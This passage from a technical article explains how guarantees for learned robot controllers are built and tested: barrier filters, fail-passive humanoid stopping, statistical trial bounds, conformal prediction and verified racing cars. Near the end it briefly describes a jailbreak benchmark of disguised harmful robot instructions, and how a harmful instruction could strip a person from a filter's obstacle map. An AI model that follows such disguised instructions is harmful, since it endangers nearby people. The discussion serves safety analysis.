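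Researchers therefore train neural networks to approximate V. Li did this for a Unitree G1, a small humanoid robot that had to walk past a bin without hitting it. One network predicts how the robot's camera and laser measurements will change, and two more estimate V and choose the safest walking command. Filters that used both camera and laser had the fewest collisions, and Li also ran them on the real robot after further training. But nobody has proved anything about the large neural networks that make up this guard, so it needs verifying just as the original controller did.

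### Changing a command as little as possible

A barrier filter adjusts the command instead of switching to another controller. At each moment it solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise |u − u_net|² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

where u_net is the network's command, u is the command that goes to the motors, and h is the barrier function. If the network's command already satisfies the condition, it goes through unchanged.

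For the cart, take h = d − v²/4 and α = 1, so h may fall at a rate of at most h. As the previous section showed, this means u ≥ 2 − 2h/v. At 1.5 metres from the wall and 2 m/s, h is 0.5 and the filter requires braking of at least 1.5 m/s². It would raise a network command of 0.5 to 1.5 but leave a command of 1.8 unchanged. At 3 metres and the same speed, the filter requires no braking and would only change a command to accelerate into coasting. If the network never braked, the filtered cart would creep towards the wall ever more slowly without reaching it.

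The value of α determines how early the filter intervenes. With α = 10, the cart could coast at 2 m/s until it was 1.2 metres from the wall, the distance at which the Simplex monitor switches to full braking. A smaller α gives smoother motion but interferes with the network more often.

### Guards for vision-language-action models

A robot arm's filter has to locate obstacles before it can avoid them. Hu, Liu and colleagues (December 2025) described in *VLSA* what they call the first barrier filter for a vision-language-action model. A separate model uses the scene and the instruction to identify the object the arm is most likely to hit. A detector locates that object, and depth cameras measure it. The software then fits one ellipsoid around the object and another around the gripper, and the barrier function measures the gap between them. Filtering a command takes about a third of a millisecond.

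Hu and colleagues tested the filter on π0.5, a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence, in 1,600 simulated episodes. The tasks included putting a bowl on top of a cabinet, with everyday objects in the way. The share of episodes with a collision fell from 82.9 to 31.1 per cent. Task success rose from 57.8 to 67.5 per cent, partly because the arm no longer knocked over obstacles that then hid the target object. On the longest tasks, however, success fell from 54.3 to 46.3 per cent. Avoiding an obstacle sometimes lifted the arm higher than it had been in most of the training data, and from there π0.5 behaved erratically.

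This filter protected only the gripper. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) covers the whole arm and whatever it is holding. It computes the barrier h from a three-dimensional map of occupied space by solving Poisson's equation, with h set to zero on every obstacle surface. In one dimension, across a corridor 2 metres wide, solving h″ = −2 with h = 0 at both walls gives h = x(2 − x), where x is the distance from one wall. This is positive between the walls and largest in the middle. Its filter applies the barrier condition at hundreds of points on the arm, and the method enlarges every obstacle slightly in the map to cover the gaps between those points.

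On the same simulated tasks, Wilkinson and colleagues' filter cut the collision rate from 76.9 to 8.8 per cent. Average task success rose from 49.1 to 55.5 per cent, but fell from 49.5 to 39.0 per cent on tasks that varied the object to pick up. Some tasks failed because π0.5 reached for the wrong object and the filter blocked the arm from touching it. Wilkinson and colleagues also reran Hu and colleagues' filter, which had more collisions (27.0 per cent) but completed more tasks (68.1 per cent). The two filters completed tasks without any collision at about the same rate, 52.1 and 54.4 per cent.

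Moving obstacles are harder to guard against. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) presents a filter that guards the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids and tracks the obstacle from camera images. On a real tabletop arm, the filter reduced episodes with obstacle contact from 11 of 16 to 3 of 16, but completed placements also fell from 13 to 11.

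| Work | Test | Collisions without filter | Collisions with filter | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Simulation, still obstacles | 82.9% | 31.1% | 57.8% | 67.5% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | Simulation, still obstacles | 76.9% | 8.8% | 49.1% | 55.5% |
| Agarwal | Simulation, still obstacles | 83.4% | 27.0% | 60.0% | 60.3% |
| Agarwal | Simulation, six conditions, mostly moving obstacles | 65.6% | 27.3% | 62.9% | 61.4% |
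| Agarwal | Real arm, 16 episodes each | 11 | 3 | 13 | 11 |

The figures are not strictly comparable. In simulation, Agarwal counts a collision whenever the obstacle moves by more than a millimetre, while Wilkinson and colleagues exclude some contacts they attribute to the simulator. But all of these filters greatly reduced collisions, and none eliminated them.

Some collisions remain even though the filters come with theorems. Hu and colleagues' theorem assumes that the ellipsoids completely enclose the gripper and the obstacle, and they attribute most of the remaining collisions to perception errors. Agarwal's results suggest that perception errors are only part of the explanation. In one condition with a moving obstacle, collisions occurred in 22.4 per cent of episodes, and giving the filter the obstacle's exact shape and motion reduced this only to 18.4 per cent. The filter also approximates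 how the arm's links move, leaves the elbow and upper arm unguarded, and treats the obstacle as stationary between updates. Agarwal therefore presents the reduction in collisions as an experimental result rather than a guarantee.

### Guards for humanoids

Guards for walking robots usually adjust where the robot goes and leave balance to the learned controller. Yang, Werner and colleagues put their filter above the walking controller of a Unitree G1, where it changes the requested walking velocity. A walking robot follows such requests imprecisely, so they recorded about six minutes of walking and trained a network to predict the error. Their condition is

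E[h(next)] ≥ αh(now)

where E is the expected value and α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.9, the barrier may lose at most a tenth of its value per step on average.

This limits the probability of a collision over a fixed number of steps, provided the predicted errors are realistic. The limits for successive periods add up, so a limit of 1 per cent per period guarantees nothing after 100 periods. With an ordinary barrier filter, the real robot either hit the obstacle or took almost twice as long to reach the goal, while with the new filter it got past without contact. The robot also walked outdoors among pedestrians, but Yang, Werner and colleagues don't report collision rates for the hardware.

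Other guards act on the arms or the whole body. In *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching*, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026) filtered the commands that a person sent to a G1 through a virtual-reality headset. The robot had to operate one of two neighbouring electrical switches while keeping its tool at least 5 centimetres from the other. It succeeded in 10 of 12 attempts and never operated the wrong switch. In a separate simulated task, all nine attempts with the filter succeeded safely, compared with five of nine without it. A person gave the commands, but a filter of this kind works the same way on commands from a network.

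*Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots* (2026) applies barrier filters to learned whole-body movements, either to the network's target motion or to the joint commands it outputs. *Collision-Aware Humanoid Whole-Body Control under Imperfect Tracking Targets* (2026) uses a learned layer instead of a barrier filter and demonstrates it on a Digit humanoid, but the layer has no barrier condition to support a proof. In *CBF-RL* (2025), a humanoid trains with a barrier filter and then climbs stairs without one. This may produce a better controller, but it removes the filter that the run-time guarantee depended on.

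Filters are also sold commercially. In *Scaling Robots Beyond the Safety Cage with Andrew Singletary and Amir Sharif*, the notes to a Machine Minds podcast interview, two executives of 3Laws Robotics say their company grew out of a decade of academic research on safety-critical control. They say that conventional industrial safety relies on stopping robots, and that frequent stops, gridlock and manual resets make fleets less productive. 3Laws aims to keep machines moving safely instead, and says its markets include warehouse robots, vehicles and aircraft. The executives also acknowledge that an academic proof is not yet a product, which has to cope with broken sensors and satisfy regulators. The notes give the company's own account and include no performance figures.

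### Bad measurements and impossible commands

Suppose the cart's distance sensor reads 20 centimetres too high. The filter keeps the measured distance above v²/4, so the cart can hit the wall while the sensor still shows 20 centimetres. Engineers can fix this by subtracting the largest possible error from every reading, but they have to know how large that error can be. A camera's error may have no useful limit. In 6 of 624 episodes in one of Agarwal's experiments, the model that names the obstacle produced the wrong phrase, so the filter applied the barrier to a different object. Even a correct barrier calculation may offer no protection from the actual obstacle in such a case.

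There may also be no safe command. If a person steps out 0.9 metres in front of a cart moving at 2 m/s, h becomes −0.1 and the filter requires braking of 2.1 m/s². The brakes can provide only 2 m/s², so the optimisation problem has no solution. Full braking is still the best choice, but the cart will hit the person. To rule this out, the designers would have to expand the disturbance set W to include people who appear suddenly, and the cart would have to slow down before every doorway.

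Designers must also decide what the robot does when the problem has no solution. Liu and colleagues hold the arm still. Agarwal's software sends the network's original command to the motors, so the guard does nothing when the danger is greatest. Agarwal records these cases and lists a certified fallback as future work.

### Why a humanoid can't simply switch off

Holding still is a good fallback for an arm bolted to the floor. If someone cuts its power, the arm stops and needs neither electricity nor software to stay still. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites a Siemens emergency stop that cuts power through two monitored switches. Those switches have a calculated rate of about one dangerous failure per 690 million hours.

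A humanoid that loses power mid-step falls over. The G1 is 1.32 metres tall and weighs about 40 kilograms, so it could injure someone standing next to it. Its safe state is standing still, which requires it to keep balancing with working motors, sensors and software. Ding and colleagues call this the fail-passive gap. The emergency stop therefore depends on the learned balance controller, one of the components whose failures the guard was supposed to protect against.

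Stopping gently also takes time. If the robot has one foot in the air, it usually has to complete the step first, and braking too hard can tip it over. Ding and colleagues measured stopping times of 0.3 to 1 second for a G1, and a worst-case total of about 1.1 seconds from the moment a person crosses a light curtain. Safety engineers assume that people walk at 1.6 m/s, so a person could cover almost 1.8 metres in that time. The robot's work area measured 3 by 1.5 metres. The robot came to a stable stand in all 12 tests in which the researchers cut communication with it, but 12 tests are too few to show that failures are rare.

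A monitor could stop the robot before a safe stop becomes impossible. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, recorded a G1 carrying objects and replayed moments from the recordings in a simulator. They ran the backup stopping controller from each moment and noted whether the robot reached a stable pose without falling or hitting anything. They then trained a neural network to predict the outcome. This is a Simplex design in which both the monitor and the backup controller are learned.

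On recordings from the real robot that were not used to train it, the monitor identified 94.1 per cent of the states from which stopping was unsafe, but raised a false alarm in 30 per cent of the safe states. In simulation, its accuracy on unsafe states dropped from 88.8 to 74.7 per cent when the floor had more grip than in training, because the robot is more likely to tip over in a sudden stop if its feet don't slide. In many of the unsafe cases, the robot stayed on its feet but hit something with its upper body while stopping. The stopping controller moves the arms to a standard position without accounting for nearby objects.

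Sun and colleagues argue that their monitor can meet SIL 2, a reliability level for safety equipment, because a stricter alarm threshold raised its accuracy on unsafe states above 99 per cent in simulation. That threshold also caused false alarms in 38 per cent of safe states. Three of the same researchers worked on a later, more cautious paper by Ding and colleagues, who say that a monitor learned from data can reduce the risk but doesn't by itself provide an argument that could be certified. The later view seems right, since the accuracy figure applies to the states in one set of simulations and doesn't give the rate of dangerous failures in use.

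### Harm without a collision

Barrier filters for robot arms work with shapes, positions and speeds. If someone tells a robot to pour bleach into a kettle, the robot can do it without touching anything it is supposed to avoid, and h stays positive throughout. The filter has worked correctly, because its specification doesn't cover what is in the bottle.

Some instructions could weaken the filter. A robot has to touch the object it picks up and the place where it puts it down, so Wilkinson and colleagues' software uses the task description to remove both from the map of obstacles. If the instruction were to put a hot pan on someone's lap and the detector found the lap, the software could remove that part of the person from the map. *Your Model Already Knows*, a 2026 paper on attention-guided filters, uses the vision-language-action model's attention to identify which objects to avoid, so the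 filter depends on the model it is supposed to guard against.

A harmful instruction therefore needs a different safeguard, one that takes its meaning into account. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes a design with semantic, physical and operational layers for robots controlled by its Gemini models. The company compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese because each has holes but together they stop most accidents. The semantic layer relies on the model's ability to reason about danger. In one example, Gemini Robotics 1.5 identifies the risk of a shock in a video of a child near an electrical outlet and estimates the last moment at which someone could intervene.

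Layers help most when they fail for different reasons. If three layers each independently miss one danger in ten, one danger in a thousand gets past all three. If all three rely on the same camera, and its view is blocked one time in fifty, they can all fail together that often. A laser scanner connected to a separate stopping circuit would add more protection than a third model using the same images.

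Google DeepMind designed its models to stop work when a person enters the robot's operating area, but it describes this feature as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". It also says that it has not tested the models on every make of robot, and that customers are responsible for using the models and their own equipment safely.

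## Statistical guarantees from trials and simulation

Nobody has proved that a humanoid will always stop safely, so engineers count how often it does. When Ding and colleagues cut communication with a G1 humanoid, it came to a stable standing position in all 12 tests. A short calculation gives the strongest guarantee that these results can support.

### What a clean record is worth

Suppose a robot fails each trial with probability p, independently of the other trials. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to one in twenty:

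(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 12 clean trials the limit is 22 per cent, so Ding and colleagues' tests can't rule out a robot that falls over one time in five. For 300 clean trials the limit is still about 1 per cent. It would take about 600 clean trials to rule out the cart that brakes too late from one starting state in 200. One failure in 300 trials raises the limit from 1 to 1.6 per cent.

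The 95 per cent confidence level means that, of the robots that fail more often than the limit, fewer than one in twenty would produce such a clean record. The chance that a robot with a clean record has a failure rate below the limit may not be 95 per cent, because it also depends on how many of the robots that reach the test are unreliable.

For a robot that works continuously, engineers count failures per hour. If the failure rate is λ, the chance of running T hours without a failure is e^(−λT), which falls to 0.05 when T is about 3/λ. To show with 95% confidence that a robot has less than one dangerous failure per million hours, a limit similar to those in machinery safety standards, engineers would need about 3 million hours without one. This would take one robot about 340 years of running day and night. A thousand robots could finish in four months, provided that none of them failed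 and nobody changed the software.

The trials also have to be independent. If a robot makes 300 runs over ten days and its failures depend on the angle of the sun, the effective number of trials may be closer to 10 than to 300. With ten trials and no failures, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 26 per cent.

### A billionth of a chance

In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA applied this kind of calculation to the software that flies aircraft, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They explain that software can have a failure probability even though it doesn't wear out and always produces the same outputs from the same inputs. The inputs come from an unpredictable world, so the errors arrive at random. A trained neural network can be given a failure probability for the same reason.

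Their example is a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. It would run for an average of 10 billion hours between failures. Engineers testing one copy would wait about 1.1 million years to see a failure, or 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies.

Engineers fix each bug they find, and a "reliability growth model" extrapolates the resulting fall in the failure rate. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input had fallen from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent over the first six bugs. According to the fitted curve, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Because each remaining bug is rarer than the one before, finding the last would take about 340,000 years.

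Another proposal was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If two versions each fail independently once in 100,000 flights, both will fail on the same flight once in 10 billion. Butler and Finelli reply that no feasible experiment can establish independence at such low failure rates. Their objection also applies to the layers of protection that Google DeepMind compares to Swiss cheese.

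Aircraft software may still be safe, but engineers who believe its risk of failure is as low as one in a billion need reasons other than the number of hours it has run without failing.

### Driving to a conclusion

The target for cars is less extreme because people crash quite often. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles in 2013. For deaths, the 3/n rule gives (3 ÷ 1.09) × 100 million, or about 275 million miles without a death.

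That is the easiest version of the task. A fleet will eventually have fatal crashes, and more precise claims need far more driving:

| What the miles have to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
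| Rate lower than the human one, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

The last row also assumes an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. One hundred cars driving non-stop at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test-driving before release, at least for deaths and injuries.

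Ten years later, Waymo has nearly covered the first of these distances. By the end of June 2026, its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas. They were in about 3 crashes involving a serious injury or death, whereas average human drivers would have been in about 58 over the same distance on the same kinds of road. The 95 per cent upper limit for a count of 3 is about 8, still far below 58. Crashes with any reported injury were 82 per cent less frequent than for human drivers, and crashes that injured pedestrians were 93 per cent less frequent. The smallest reduction was in front-to-rear collisions, where injury crashes were 48 per cent less frequent.

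This is strong evidence, although Waymo made the comparison itself. The crash counts come from reports that US regulators require, and the company publishes the data for others to check. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a sober and attentive driver would be a higher standard. The comparison leaves out freeways, and none of the five areas gets much snow.

Waymo says it has too few miles to claim a result on deaths. The 275 million miles in the table would have to be driven without a death by one unchanging driver. Waymo pools data from all its software and hardware versions, which gives a fair estimate of the service's past performance but not of how next month's version will perform. It approves each new version through a separate process that includes a safety case.

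The taxis also collected most of this evidence after deployment, while carrying passengers. Robots in homes would be harder to judge this way even after release, because police have recorded car crashes for decades, but there are few comparable records of how often people injure each other while carrying boxes or loading dishwashers.

### Statistical model checking

A thousand simulators running at 100 times normal speed would cover 3 million hours of operation in 30 hours. However, the resulting limit on the failure rate applies to the simulated robot, and more runs do not correct errors in the simulator.

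Statistical model checking uses random simulations to bound the probability that a robot violates a specification. An engineer supplies a simulator, a precise specification, and a probability distribution over starting states and disturbances, then chooses an error tolerance ε and a confidence level 1 − δ. The software draws random scenarios and checks each run against the specification. If enough runs pass and none fails, then with confidence of at least 1 − δ, the probability of a violation in a new scenario from the same distribution is at most ε. With ε and δ both at 1 per cent, this requires 459 runs without a failure.

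That number is the same for a cart with two state variables and a humanoid with a hundred, and for a network with 77 parameters or 3 billion, an advantage that reachability methods lack. More than a million successful simulated flights of Li and colleagues' unproved quadrotor controller support an upper limit of about three failures per million flights, if the flights were independent random draws. The drone could still fail every time from some small set of states that the draws missed.

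Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, made this test part of training and then tried the controllers on real machines. Their method works in rounds:

1. Start with a small region of states in which a simple controller is provably stable, according to a linear model of the robot.
2. Train a neural network on scenarios from this region.
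3. Test the network on new random scenarios, with ε and δ both at 1 per cent.
4. If any scenario fails, add it to the training set and return to step 2. If none fails, enlarge the region in one direction and repeat.

The final region was 6.14 times as large as the one certified from the linear model for a cart balancing a pole, and 224 times as large for a quadrotor with twelve state variables. These appear to be ratios of volume. If so, both regions became about 1.6 times wider in each dimension, and the quadrotor's ratio is larger because it has more state variables.

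Curcio and colleagues also used ordinary reinforcement learning to train four other controllers for each machine, varying the simulated physics to make them robust. The controllers' rewards had all levelled off at similar values, which engineers often take as a sign that training is complete. In the enlarged regions, these controllers broke the safety limits in 7 to 20 per cent of cart scenarios and 15 to 54 per cent of quadrotor scenarios.

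Curcio and colleagues compared their networks with the simple linear controller on the real machines, with and without a powerful fan blowing on them. The network trained with sensor and motor noise flew the quadrotor most accurately in both conditions, while the linear controller failed when the fan was on. The cart results cover three starting positions with and without the fan. Six trials without a failure would still leave an upper limit of 39 per cent on the failure rate, so the hardware tests show that the transfer can work but provide little evidence of how often it fails.

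The networks from the first round of training had passed the statistical test for the original, smaller region. Yet one of them could not balance the real pole, and neither of the two quadrotor networks could complete its flight in a second, more detailed simulator. The second simulator's physics differed from the first's, and the flight may also have gone outside the smaller region, so the conditions no longer matched the ones sampled. Curcio and colleagues suggest using the size of the verified region to judge whether a controller is ready for hardware. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from only two machines.

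Repeated testing also raises the chance that a controller that should fail will pass. A controller that breaks the rules in just over 1 per cent of scenarios has a nearly 1 per cent chance of passing the test. If a search produced 50 such controllers and tested each one, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 40 per cent. Curcio and colleagues restart the test from scratch after each repair, so scenarios a controller trained on don't count towards its passing. But the stated confidence still applies only to one test of one controller, so a long search needs a stricter δ or a fresh test at the end.

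### PAC-Bayes bounds

An engineer who trains a controller in 300 simulated rooms until it succeeds in all of them can't put those 300 successes into the 3/n formula. The network may have learned the peculiarities of these particular rooms. Testing in new rooms solves the problem, but PAC-Bayes bounds make it possible to use the training rooms themselves. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".)

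Before training, the engineer chooses a probability distribution P over controllers, for instance a bell curve for each weight in the network. Training produces a second distribution Q, and the robot uses a controller drawn at random from Q. One common form of the bound says that, with confidence 1 − δ over the choice of N training rooms,

failure rate in new rooms ≤ failure rate in training rooms + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N]

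Both rates are averages over Q. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(Q‖P), measures how far training has moved the distribution over controllers from P. Memorising the training rooms would require a large divergence, so the resulting bound would be weak.

For example, suppose the controllers fail in 2 per cent of 1,000 training rooms, KL is 5, and δ is 1 per cent. The second term is 8.3 per cent, so with 99 per cent confidence the failure rate in new rooms is at most 10.3 per cent. With 10,000 rooms and the same failure rate and KL, the limit falls to 4.7 per cent. If the engineer ran a finished controller in 1,000 new rooms and saw 20 failures, the limit at the same confidence would be about 3.3 per cent. PAC-Bayes is therefore most useful when new rooms are scarce, or when the engineer wants to train the controller to lower the bound. In both cases, the new rooms must come from the same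 distribution as the training rooms.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction puts a margin of error around a prediction. Suppose a network predicts where a pedestrian will be in one second. The engineer sets aside 99 recorded cases that the network was not trained on, measures the prediction error in each, and sorts the errors by size. If the 95th smallest is 40 centimetres, the robot draws a circle of radius 40 centimetres around each new prediction. The probability that the pedestrian will be inside the circle is at least 95 per cent.

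The argument assumes only exchangeability, meaning that the new case and the 99 old ones are equally likely to have come in any order. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 95 per cent chance of being among the 95 smallest. *Conformal Robust Control of Linear Systems* (Patel, Rayan and Tewari, 2024) gives the required rank for n old cases as (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the permitted error rate. The guarantee holds for a network of any size or quality, but a less accurate network gets a larger circle.

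The guarantee has several limits when a robot relies on it. It is an average over all cases, so the circles could be right in every corridor and wrong at every doorway if doorways made up 5 per cent of the data. A robot that makes a new prediction each second would average about three misses a minute. Very small error rates need as much data as before, since an α of one in a million requires 999,999 calibration cases. The robot's own behaviour can also break exchangeability. If it passes closer to people because the circles are small, people will move differently from those in the recordings.

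Patel and colleagues predict a system's linear dynamics from its design, then use conformal prediction to bound how far the true dynamics may lie from the prediction. They look for a controller that stabilises every system within that bound. The data determine the set of models, and a proof like those in earlier sections covers every model in it. The result holds with probability 1 − α over new designs from the same source. Their calibration data contain only estimates of the true dynamics, so the method needs an additional argument to cover the estimation error.

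### The Mercedes-Benz trial

Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, introduced Google DeepMind's newest vision-language-action model on 10 November. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the company and its partners tried the model on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid picked metal brackets out of loose bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed. Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands, while a second Gemini model kept track of the overall job. The success rate was 96 per cent, with no stated margin of error.

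This is a good result for a learned controller working outside a laboratory. *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) reports that Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said performance dropped only slightly when the robot moved to the real line, after a few weeks of additional training. But 凤凰网 notes that Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts, how long they took or the pace of the line. The number of attempts matters because with 48 successes in 50, the robot's true success rate could be as low as 88 per cent, while with 960 in 1,000, a rate below about 95 per cent is unlikely.

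A success rate also depends on what counts as one attempt. If 96 per cent is the rate for a single bracket and a container needs ten, the robot will fill about two containers in three without a mistake.

The figure doesn't transfer to other jobs either. In Google DeepMind's own tests, the same model succeeded 93 per cent of the time at closing a toolbox lid, 75 per cent at moving a hanging mug to a table, and 52 per cent at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). Success rates can differ even between closely related actions. The previous model, Gemini Robotics 2, succeeded in 92 per cent of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36 per cent of attempts to screw one in, according to humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*.

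### Task failure and dangerous failure

A 96 per cent success rate measures how often the robot completes its task, not how often it operates safely. Most of the failures could be harmless, such as brackets that slipped back into the bin. Some successful trials could still be dangerous, since a robot can put every bracket in the right place while swinging its elbow past a worker's head.

In Hu and colleagues' simulations of π0.5 without a filter, the arm completed its task in 57.8 per cent of episodes and hit an obstacle in 82.9 per cent. These rates add up to 140.7 per cent, so the arm must have done both in at least 40.7 per cent of episodes. The success rate alone counts all of those episodes as successes, despite the collisions.

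The two rates also need very different amounts of evidence. A few hundred attempts are enough to measure a success rate near 96 per cent to within a few points. Suppose the Apollo robot had made 1,000 attempts of one minute each, or less than 17 hours of work, and hurt nobody. By the 3/n rule, its rate of dangerous failures could still be as high as 0.18 per hour, or 180,000 per million hours. The true rate may be far lower, but 1,000 attempts are too few to show it.

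Google DeepMind published a safety figure for a different model on the same day. 凤凰网 reports that the company's new ASIMOV-Jailbreak test contains hundreds of harmful instructions for robots, disguised as normal requests. Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5 per cent of them, compared with 82 per cent for Gemini Robotics ER 2. That is a large improvement, but the percentage is hard to convert into a probability of harm because attackers don't choose instructions at random. Someone who finds a wording that works can reuse it and share it with others.

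## Where a valid proof fails to protect the real robot

A proof covers only what people wrote into the model M, the disturbance set W and the unsafe set U, whereas trials on a real robot include whatever the floor, the sensors and the computer actually do. A robot with a correct proof can still hurt someone if the floor is more slippery than the one modeled in M, or if U does not include that kind of harm.

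### A wet floor

The cart's proof says that 1 metre is enough to stop from 2 m/s, and it assumes brakes that slow the cart at 2 m/s². Suppose a wet floor cuts this to 1.5 m/s². After 1 metre of full braking,

v² = 2² − 2 × 1.5 × 1 = 1

so the cart hits the wall at 1 m/s. It needed 1.33 metres. Charles Rohrs's simulations in 1982 had exposed the same weakness in correct theorems about adaptive controllers.

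The usual remedy is to prove the guarantee for a range of dynamics. If the braking can be anything from 1.5 to 2 m/s², the worst case is 1.5, and the safety condition becomes d ≥ v²/3. This makes the cart overly cautious on a dry floor, where at 2 m/s it starts braking 33 centimetres earlier than it needs to. If the range has to include ice, where braking might be only 0.2 m/s², the cart must allow 10 metres to stop from 2 m/s, and it may go no faster than 0.63 m/s when it is 1 metre from the wall. Recht remarks in *Reticulating Splines* that people hate robust control, the branch of control theory that plans for such worst cases, because it gives them conservative controllers.

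The proof also has to cover errors that occur together. A cart moving at 2 m/s starts braking 1.2 metres from the wall. On a damp floor that cuts its braking to 1.75 m/s², it stops in 1.14 metres. On the tilted floor from earlier, which reduces braking by 0.2 m/s², it stops in 1.11 metres. On a floor that is both damp and tilted, it needs 1.29 metres and hits the wall. Recht describes a similar problem in systems with many inputs and outputs, which can look stable when engineers consider each error separately but turn out to be unstable.

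Similar methods exist for neural controllers. *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Through Keep-Close Approach* (Zenati and Aouf, 2026) compares the uncertain robot with a robust reference model and calculates how far the two can drift apart in the worst case. The paper applies this analysis, which allows for unmodelled dynamics and time delays, to a one-link robot arm and an Apollo lander. An engineer still has to specify how large the unmodelled effects can be.

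### Friction, contact, wear and people

Friction shows how hard that is. Tests on dry and wet linoleum give a range of friction values that doesn't cover spilled cooking oil. Engineers who train controllers in simulation often draw the friction at random, and Recht asks what the right distribution would be. A worst-case proof needs no distribution, but it needs a lower limit on friction, and people are least likely to have measured the most slippery floors. A more detailed simulator may not help either. Recht mentions a driving study in which a simple, inaccurate model of the car worked as well as a more accurate one, and says nobody knows how accurate a simulator needs to be.

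When a robot touches an object, a small error in the assumed friction can completely change the outcome. Two fingers that each press on a cup with 5 newtons can hold up to 5 newtons of weight if the friction coefficient is 0.5, enough for a 450-gram cup. If the coefficient is 0.4, they can hold only 4 newtons, and the cup falls. The robot can squeeze harder to gain a margin, but that could crush a paper cup.

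As a robot wears, the assumptions behind its proof can stop being true. The cart's brakes may manage 1.5 m/s² on a wet floor when new and 1.3 a year later. Engineers can check the braking assumption, for example by having the cart brake hard at the start of every shift and taking it out of service if it slows too gently, though this test won't detect a puddle elsewhere on the route.

People have no equations of motion, so a proof has to assume a limit on what they do. Safety engineers assume a walking speed of 1.6 m/s. A person walking towards the cart at up to that speed can walk into it even when it is stationary, so a proof can guarantee at most that the cart will have stopped by the time they touch. That guarantee no longer holds if the person runs. From 2 m/s with the weaker brakes, the cart takes 1.33 seconds to stop. It covers 1.33 metres in that time and the person covers 2.13, so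 the cart has to start braking when they are about 3.5 metres apart. If the person is 1 metre away, the cart may go no faster than about 0.76 m/s.

### The verified racing car

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, tested verified controllers on a small physical racing car that drove through corridors with right-angled turns at up to about 2.4 m/s. A neural network steered the car using distances measured by 21 laser rays. For each of 12 networks, they used a tool called Verisig to try to prove that the car would stay at least 30 centimetres from the walls for seven seconds from any starting point in a strip 20 centimetres wide. Verisig divided the strip into pieces half a centimetre wide, and into narrower pieces if the proof failed. It verified seven networks. For the other five, the tool ran out of time or crashed, so nobody knows whether those networks met the specification.

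Each network then drove the real car ten times in a corridor with most of the reflective surfaces covered, and ten times with them uncovered. These are the runs in which the car did not hit a wall:

| Result of verification | Networks | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved with 0.5 cm pieces | 5 | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Proved only with 0.2 cm pieces | 2 | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
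| Not proved | 5 | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

Two controllers with valid proofs crashed in 18 of their 20 runs in the ordinary corridor because the observation model left out reflections. The model calculated the length of each laser ray from the positions of the walls, but when a real ray bounced off a shiny surface, the scanner detected nothing in that direction.

Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification was strongly correlated with safe behaviour when the surfaces were covered. Their figures give little support for this, because the unverified networks did just as well in that condition. The difficulty of the proof may be more informative. In the simulated drives they plotted, one of the two networks that needed narrower pieces and one that Verisig never verified were both very sensitive to their starting position. But the same training algorithm produced both networks that needed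 narrower pieces, while a different one produced all five that were easier to verify, so the algorithm may explain the difference.

If missing readings were added to W, a proof would have to cover every pattern of missing rays, and there are 20,349 ways to lose five out of 21. It would also need a controller that avoids crashing despite the missing rays, and neither training algorithm produced one. When Ivanov and colleagues deleted five rays near the corner in simulation, the four networks they tried crashed in 17 to 76 per cent of runs, much as on the real car.

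### Why a camera has no equation

A simple equation can describe a laser scan of a plain corridor, because the length of each ray depends only on the walls and on the car's position and direction. A camera image also depends on paint, shadows, dirt on the lens and everything else in view. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that no established method exists for modelling the range of images a system might receive.

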